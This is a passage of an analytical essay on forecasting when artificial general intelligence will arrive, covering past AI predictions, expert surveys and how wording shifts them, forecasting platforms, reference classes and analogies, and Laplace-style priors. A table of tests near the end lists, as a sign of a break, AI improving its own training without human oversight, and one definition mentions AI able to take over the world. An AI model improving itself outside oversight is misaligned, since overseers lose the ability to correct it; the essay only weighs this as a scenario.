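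Muehlhauser has a stronger case with a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon alone for months.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good publicly guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

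Other researchers were more cautious. Of 67 British and American computer scientists who answered a survey in 1972, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. The periods given by the first two groups have passed, but the third and largest group may still be right.

### Whether old hype should lower today's estimates

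Muehlhauser investigated the common view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic too. He found only one period, from about 1956 to 1973, when leading researchers often promised human-level AI within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. Researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, while urging colleagues not to overclaim. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992.

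He doesn't say how many years, if any, to add to today's estimates, and his history gives little basis for a number. A handful of scientists with similar ideas made the famous early promises, so the failure of those promises is closer to one bad forecast than to a dozen independent ones. This failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates from AI researchers, but only a weak reason to think today's dates are too early.

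Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful listener could have known at the time to doubt the optimists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI research in 1965 that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40.

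Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) are less hopeful in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They argue that by all reasonable measures, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, should have been more reliable than the predictions of Dreyfus, an outsider. Dreyfus's predictions turned out to be more reliable. But a listener in the early 1960s could have found a sceptic inside the field in Shannon, who had also been at Dartmouth and was probably more eminent than Simon or Minsky. The listener would still have needed a reason to believe Shannon over the others.

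### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with a database of 257 predictions about AI and analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Because 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, they concluded that expert predictions were hard to distinguish from non-expert ones.

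They also tested and rejected a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date. They had treated predictions based on "expert authority" as predictions by experts, so Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

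Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but seem to differ. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests, as rough guesses, that choosing forecasters from optimistic groups makes the median date about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary public statements makes it less than a decade earlier.

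The dataset has other problems. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group cut it from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person and entries collected in a biased way. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the remainder came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to that circle of futurists and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which commissioned the collection. People with different contacts might have collected predictions with quite different dates.

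Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the others, and took this as a sign that newer predictions might share their faults. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it was very old or named a fairly near date, so few of the failed predictions could have looked far ahead. The cluster around twenty years is probably real, but it isn't necessarily an error. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't arrived yet, forecasters would be right to predict the same wait whenever they were asked.

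### How wording moved the date by 77 years

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. The researchers asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, they gave this a 50% chance of happening within 45 years.

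They asked a smaller group when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This group gave an even chance of that happening within 122 years. But machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for all occupations can't be later than the date for all tasks.

Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the question about all occupations came after a list of questions about particular jobs. People who have just pictured a surgeon at work may think of more obstacles than people asked about "every task". Other answers support this explanation. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, but expected automating the job of an AI researcher to take 109 years. For North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years.

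A subtler change in wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some experts for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening by a given year. A consistent person's answers to the two questions should match. But when the event was AI passing a test of image classification, the first group said 2020, while the second group put the chance by 2026 at only 50%. Grace and colleagues knew of no evidence about which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

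The survey has had three more rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives results up to 2023. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results of the fourth round, from December 2024.

| Survey year | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
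| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates are now much earlier than in 2016, but the gap is still more than half a century. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey aren't sure why. Specialists can also confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap but pairs it with an older survey's definition, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a stricter definition.

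The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, had a different problem with wording. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as though it were the probability of the scenario. For example, if every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all answer 23% while giving no chance to a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its reporting after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

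### Milestones that came due

Grace's 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones. In June 2023 Alexander compared the experts' median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast and six that arrived late or were overdue, and he was impressed. The experts had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did.

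His even score depends on six early arrivals that all had a forecast date of 2026. When Alexander graded the list, a milestone due in 2026 could count as early but not yet as late. The nine milestones that the experts had expected before 2023 are a fairer sample, since those could have come early or late. None of them came early. AI won at poker on time, reached three others within about a year of the forecast, and had not yet managed the remaining five, which included folding laundry and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

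But six of the 15 milestones due in 2026 had arrived by the middle of 2023, and most of these involved language or code. So the experts seem to have expected too much from AI in games and physical work, and too little in language. The grading is subjective. Alexander counts AI as able to transcribe speech in varied accents and to build a 3D scene from a video in one table, but not in another. On the stricter grading, only four milestones came early.

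Part of the survey's larger forecast can now be scored too. In 2016 the experts gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2025. That didn't happen, but it hardly counts against the forecast, which implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

A second panel answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 and did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than this panel expected. None could have been late yet, because the panel's earliest date was 2024 and he was grading in 2023. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If they had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived that early.

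The 2022 panel was also wrong about what AI could already do. It expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but an AI had beaten a champion of that tournament in 2019. Grace had kept this and a few other milestones that AI had already reached so that the list would match the first survey, and Alexander wondered whether this had confused people. He therefore looked at five milestones that the experts had said would take between four and ten years, and that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended. Because a single product reached all five, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

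Alexander suspects that many experts predict a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If they had given the same wait in both surveys, their predicted dates would have moved six years later. The median milestone's date moved three years later, a slower slip than Takeda and colleagues found in fusion forecasts.

### People who practise forecasting

Practised forecasters might do better than AI researchers who rarely think about dates. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on the scoring scale overall, but by only 0.88 on AI questions. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

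Its users' forecasts about general AI have been less steady. Alexander describes two of their questions. The easier one is about a system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one is about a system that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both systems must also explain their choices and pass a Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that they are human. The users' forecast for the easier system fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose again by about 15 years, and then fell sharply in April 2022. Alexander thinks there was hardly any reason for the rise.

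The date for the harder question has since settled. Yudkowsky and Soares reported a date of 2033 for general AI in 2023, and in July 2026 the date on Metaculus's own list was October 2032. On balance, little seems to have surprised the forecasters, though they could still be wrong.

METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this measure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the starting value as 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the panel's median date for reaching eight hours was 2030.

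The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. But their forecasts also resemble those in the old surveys, in which people asked for a year gave answers inconsistent with those of people asked for a quantity. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were more consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028.

### The current spread of dates

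In 2026 people still gave dates decades apart, partly because they were forecasting different events.

| Who | Event | Date with an even chance, unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passes the easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passes the harder set of tests | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI, powerful enough to take over the world and double the pace of progress | 2038 |
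| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | All occupations are automatable | 2098 |

Alexander gives his dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he also puts the chance of such AI at 25% by 2027 and 75% by 2045.

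Definitions explain only some of the spread. The LEAP experts were asked about mainly non-physical occupations, which should be easier for AI than every task, yet their date of 2050 is eight years later than the one AI researchers gave for every task. Their date would be later still if it did not assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panellists also disagree widely. According to the 2026 review of AGI forecasting, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

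Survey results also depend on who answers. Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited answered the 2024 survey, and that the respondents probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. News articles can also misreport forecasts. Kokotajlo and the other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, say in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* that articles about their revised dates contain substantial errors.

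Readers may want to add years to all these dates because of the early hype, or subtract years because of the 2022 panel. Alexander advises against both, arguing that many forecasters have already considered these biases and that a reader who corrects for them again is replacing hundreds of people's judgment with her own guess. This is a sensible warning against picking whichever bias suits one's views, but it gives the survey dates too much credit, since rewording the question can move them by half a century. Widening the range of dates is easier to justify than shifting it in either direction.

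A newer and much smaller survey, from October 2026, gives the earliest dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five.

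In the same survey, 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Two thirds thought it already existed or would within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have given both answers. Unless they contradicted themselves, these 19 expect someone to make a fundamental discovery and turn it into AGI by about 2031.

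## Choose and weigh historical analogies

A forecaster could check that expectation by looking at how long earlier discoveries took to become working machines, but would first have to decide which discoveries to count. Fox faced the same choice with Kahneman's textbook team. He compared the team with others that had written curricula, but he could also have used other groups of academics writing a book together, or other projects for the Israeli education ministry. These comparisons would probably have given different failure rates.

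Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, the classes give different rates, and the statistics alone don't show which rate to use. Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the case in question, which has no record yet. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the problem, since people must still choose which description of the case to base their belief on.

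*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the reference class problem is milder for anyone who makes many predictions at once, although statistics still can't settle a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether a way of grouping them predicts the right number of claims. The invention of AGI is a single case, so nobody can check a choice of reference class this way beforehand.

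### Picking the class that suits

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI soon and another doubts it. The first looks at technologies that attracted many teams and a lot of money, and finds that 60% of them arrived within twenty years. The second looks at goals that researchers had already pursued for decades without success, and finds that only 5% were achieved within twenty years. These figures are invented, but AGI does belong to both classes, so both forecasters can do the arithmetic correctly and claim to be taking the outside view.

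Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view much more, but by the time he wrote *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he thought the phrase was doing more harm than good. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by it, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods, nudging an estimate to allow for a bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One example he gave of such a use was Tom Davidson's four reference classes for transformative AI.

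He objects that people defend their hunches with research that supports forecasting from reference classes. He wants to keep the term for larger sets of closely similar cases and call anything looser an analogy. By that standard, a comparison between AGI and nuclear energy is an analogy.

Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view". A reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term, and that listeners could ask what a speaker means by it. Kokotajlo called this suggestion "very sensible", though he stood by his own proposal. Asking is probably enough, because the believer and the doubter would both lose most of their false authority if they had to name their reference class and explain why they chose it.

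### Where cases are many and alike

Reference classes work best for things that people build repeatedly. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a method he developed for British transport projects. A planner finds comparable past projects, plots how far each went over budget, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg had data on 172 completed road projects, and 80% of them had overrun by no more than 32%. A planner who estimates a road will cost £100 million and wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should ask for £132 million. If she will accept an even chance, £115 million is enough.

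In 2004 the consultants Ove Arup used these figures to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. From past rail projects, the consultants estimated that the line would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance, without having to predict what would go wrong in Edinburgh. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, planners have also used the method in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland.

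The method helps less when projects vary more. For computer systems, Flyvbjerg could offer only a range of 10% to 200% to add to the budget, which he took from an earlier review. He grants that classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a class "involves both art and science" even for bridges and railways.

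His classes also contain only completed projects. This matters little when forecasting the cost of a road, since most roads that people start get finished. It would ruin a forecast about breakthroughs, because the main question there is how many efforts never succeed.

### A test of structured analogies

Few people have tested whether forecasters do better with a handful of loosely similar cases. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, among them a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts and excluded eight answers from experts who still recognised one. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes.

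Some experts just chose an outcome, while others first listed every similar conflict they could think of, rated each one's similarity out of ten, and marked which of the possible outcomes was closest to how it had ended. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome marked for the most similar conflict as the forecast, even if the expert had predicted a different one.

| How the forecast was made | Number of forecasts | Correct |
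|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Expert's unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Expert's most similar analogy | 97 | 46% |
| The same, from experts with two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| The same, from those who also had direct experience of the closest one | 23 | 60% |

Experts did worse when they overrode their own analogies. In 22 cases an expert predicted an outcome that the analogies didn't imply, and only 25% of those predictions were right, against 45% for the outcomes the analogies implied. Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussing the case with colleagues helped.

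These results are encouraging but fragile. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted anyone who couldn't think of an analogy as unaided, so the experts who used analogies may have done better because they knew more about similar conflicts. This is less of a worry because the people without analogies did slightly better than the other unaided experts. Much of the gain came from the dam case, where accuracy rose from 50% to 92%. Without that case, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage points to about 10.

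It is unclear how much of this advantage would carry over to technology. Disputes over pay and takeovers are common, so experts can draw on ones they took part in, but nobody has direct experience of several inventions comparable to AGI. Green and Armstrong's experts also chose from a short list of outcomes without dates, whereas people most want to know when a breakthrough will happen. The conflict closest to technology concerned how many plants a manufacturer would build to use an expensive new process. Accuracy was 36% without analogies (5 of 14 answers) and 38% with them (3 of 8), which is too few answers to tell whether analogies helped. Even in that case, the experts had to predict only what managers would decide, not whether the process could work.

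### A procedure for a handful of cases

Someone who has only analogies can still make it harder to pick the ones that suit her:

1. Describe the target neutrally, and fix a rule for the date at which to judge each past case.
2. List candidates before looking up how they turned out, and include failures and unfinished efforts.
3. Decide which features should matter, and why.
4. Score each candidate on what people knew at the time.
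5. Look at the outcomes.

The description of the target case alone can determine the result. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, called the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Green and Armstrong's wording was a poor choice, because people asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will tend to think of false alarms. Asking for past scientific warnings about pollution would produce a different list.

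A known physical principle matters because it shows that a breakthrough is possible in principle. If researchers can measure progress in stages, they may be able to estimate how far they have to go. More teams and more money should make the breakthrough come sooner. Secrecy mostly affects how much warning outsiders get. When a breakthrough depends on one missing idea, its date is harder to predict and it may come suddenly.

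The table applies these features to four cases and to AGI. The answers are rough judgments for illustration. One case is high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and every one known in 1985 worked only within about 23°C of absolute zero.

| Feature | Nuclear energy, 1936 | Powered flight, 1901 | Fusion power, 1955 | High-temperature superconductivity, 1985 | AGI, 2026 |
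|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principle? | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, since brains exist |
| Measurable stages? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Many teams? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Much money? | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Secret? | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| One missing idea? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

A simple score gives a case two points for each feature on which it matches AGI, one if the answers are a step apart (such as "yes" and "partly"), and none if they are opposites. The result depends on whether AGI needs one missing idea (the last row). If it does, the scores are close, with nuclear energy and fusion at 6 and flight and superconductivity at 5. If it doesn't, fusion scores 8, flight 7, nuclear energy 4 and superconductivity 3.

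Flight took two years and nuclear energy took six. The advance in superconductivity took one year, when two physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory found a ceramic that superconducts more than 30°C above absolute zero. Fusion power has not arrived after seventy-one years. On the view that AGI is not missing any single idea, the two cases most like it are flight and fusion, which had very different outcomes.

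The waits are also short partly because of the starting dates chosen. Counting from 1901 ensures a short wait for flight, while counting from 1850 would give a wait of fifty-three years. It would be better to count from the first year of serious effort, or from a year picked at random. These four cases also break the second step of the procedure, because they are famous and everyone knows how they turned out. In a serious study, one person would draw up a list of obscure cases and another would score disguised descriptions of them, much as Green and Armstrong disguised their conflicts.

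### Weighting the classes

With enough cases to form several classes, a forecaster can average them instead of choosing one. Suppose she has three classes for some technology, with invented success rates over twenty years of 60%, 20% and 5%. She thinks the middle class fits best and gives the three weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which must add up to 1. Her forecast is

0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 12% + 10% + 1.5% = 23.5%

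More than half of the total comes from the class she trusts least. If she raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the middle class's weight to 0.3, the forecast becomes 31.5%. The change is the weight she moved times the gap between the two rates, here 0.2 × 40 = 8 percentage points. Moving the same weight from the 5% class to the 20% class would add only 3 points. She should therefore spend most of her effort checking whether the 60% class fits.

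A forecaster's preference can also bias the choice of weights. The believer might choose 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and get 46.5%, while the doubter chooses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and gets 13.5%. Their forecasts differ by 33 percentage points even though they agree about every past case. But each now has to defend specific weights, which are easier to argue about than a bare claim that history supports their view.

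Averaging isn't always an improvement. Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 of their experts' analogies in four ways, some of which gave more weight to closer analogies. With each method, the forecasts were right for 39% or 40% of the conflicts, compared with 46% when they used only each expert's closest analogy. This is weak evidence about probabilities for technologies, since their forecasts were single choices from a list, but it is a reason not to add poor classes to a good one. Classes may also overlap, and if nuclear energy is in two of the three, the forecaster has counted it twice.

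### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think AI should be compared to ordinary technologies. They count electricity and the internet as ordinary, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They offer "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

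Their argument depends on distinguishing the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the spread of those products. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the invention, a code editor that uses them is a product, and people making simple apps with it are early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products, so a better model won't necessarily change the economy quickly.

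This is a reasonable account of how technologies spread, but it gives little evidence about when someone will invent AGI. A person could accept all of it and still expect the invention next year. Some technologies can also do great harm before they spread. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The essay argues that the better question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and answers yes. It also argues that inferring continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, and then concluding that AI is normal, is a non sequitur. That criticism is sound because gradual change can still have unprecedented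 results, but it doesn't show that AI will have them.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others, partly because they think they have little to learn from other projects. Their projects were usually not unique, and Flyvbjerg could have shown them dozens of similar railways. But nobody has ever seen an AGI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI's abilities. Kokotajlo thought the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to study. Someone had told him that people must use it because there have been none, which he thought was exactly backwards.

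*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the normal path or heading for a "singularity", a break after which familiar trends and laws stop working.

| Test | Sign of a normal technology | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting performance | They fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee improvements | AI materially improves its own training or use without oversight |
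| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | These limits disappear |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The tests are useful because they rely on things people can observe instead of arguments over labels. But Makrehchi gives no numerical thresholds for deciding when AI has failed a test, so two people could read the same evidence differently. The forecastability test is the weakest, because AI would still pass as normal if its performance followed a smooth curve all the way to AGI.

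Makrehchi concludes that AI's typical effects are governable but that it carries a small chance of something much worse. He supports the first claim with a list of past upheavals, including the printing press, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and finds that societies eventually absorbed them all. The list has a selection effect, because only survivors can compile one, so it could not include human extinction. Whether an upheaval was absorbed also depends on which society one considers. Makrehchi counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492 as absorbed, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it.

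A forecaster who can't decide between the two sides can give some weight to the possibility that none of her classes fits. If she gives it a weight of 0.3, and her inside view of the technology gives a 40% chance, the earlier forecast of 23.5% becomes 0.7 × 23.5% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 28%. Someone who is sure that nothing in history resembles AI has to give that possibility a weight of 1. She can still cite Bohr and Fermi to show that experts misjudge what is coming, because that is a claim about experts, but she can't use how quickly nuclear energy arrived as evidence that AGI will come quickly.

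## Turn a reference class into a probability

Success rates from other technologies leave out AGI's own record. Researchers have been trying to build it since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and most of them think they haven't succeeded. Those failures should lower the forecaster's probability, but by how much depends on how easy the forecaster thought AGI would be before anyone had tried.

### Laplace's rule of succession

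The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem about the sun. Someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last *n* days, and she wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. If she divides the number of sunrises by the number of days, she gets 100%, which is far too confident after only three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every possible value of that chance was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then

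(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

or 80% after three sunrises. She would get the same answer by imagining two extra days at the beginning, one with a sunrise and one without, and then dividing sunrises by days as before.

The rule works the same way for failures. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gave them a 1/66 chance of building it in 2021. The chance that they would go on failing for sixteen years, to the end of 2036, was

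65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%. That left a 20% chance of AGI by then.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts from this calculation but rejects it because the same rule would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and a forecaster who starts out this optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

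The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, which shouldn't matter. If the scientists had counted in months instead of years, they would have got 99%, and if they had counted in two-year periods, 83%. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is, so dividing the same ten years into shorter trials makes success look more likely.

People often reason similarly without calculating, by guessing that something will last about as long again as it already has. Davidson gives an example where this guess fails, a building that has stood for a month. It would be silly to expect it to be knocked down a month from now, because we knew before it went up that most buildings last for years.

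### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption of a fixed but unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes. The most important is the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success she would have given the first year of serious effort before seeing any failures. The others are the year serious effort began, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower her estimate.

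Davidson measures the last of these in "virtual successes". Laplace's imaginary day with a sunrise was one virtual success. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, there are *v* virtual successes, and *n* trials have failed, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The table shows this for someone who began with a chance of 1 in 100.

| Virtual successes | At the start | After 50 failed years | After 100 failed years |
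|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/100 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 1 | 1/100 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Davidson thinks the estimate falls too much in the top row. Fifty failures aren't very surprising if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, so they shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth of what it was. In the bottom row the estimate barely changes, though a century of failure would be somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 37%. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

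With one virtual success, the chances of failing in each of the next *m* years cancel much as they did in Laplace's case:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1) = (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

so the chance of at least one success is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's best guess for AGI is a first-trial probability of 1/300. His definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work. After 64 failures, the chance of developing AGI within the next sixteen years is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

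This result is easy to confuse with the input. Epoch AI's popular explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly his probability for the whole period to 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply a chance of about 15% by 2036.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years, as of 1956 | Chance from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
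|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The common argument that AGI is unlikely soon because researchers have failed to build it for so long works only against optimists, as the table shows. Laplace's forecaster has to come down from 94% to 20%, but someone who started at 1 in 1,000 has learned almost nothing from 64 years of failure. Her forecast is low because she thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years, and she needs a separate reason for that belief.

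The starting year matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from the first digital computers in 1945 gives 4.1%. Counting from 2000, when by one estimate computers about as powerful as a brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. A sceptic could count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, and would still get about 3%. This is because Davidson counts all the years before 1956 as worth only 139 to 220 modern ones, since technology advanced so slowly for most of that time. Without that correction, the answer would be 0.22%.

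### Four reference classes

Davidson takes the first-trial probability from four reference classes. He chose them because he could get a number out of each, so they may not be the four most like AGI. He considers all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | What he infers | First-trial probability | His view of its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least a 3% chance of success within 100 years, more likely 25% | Above 1/3,000, cautiously about 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
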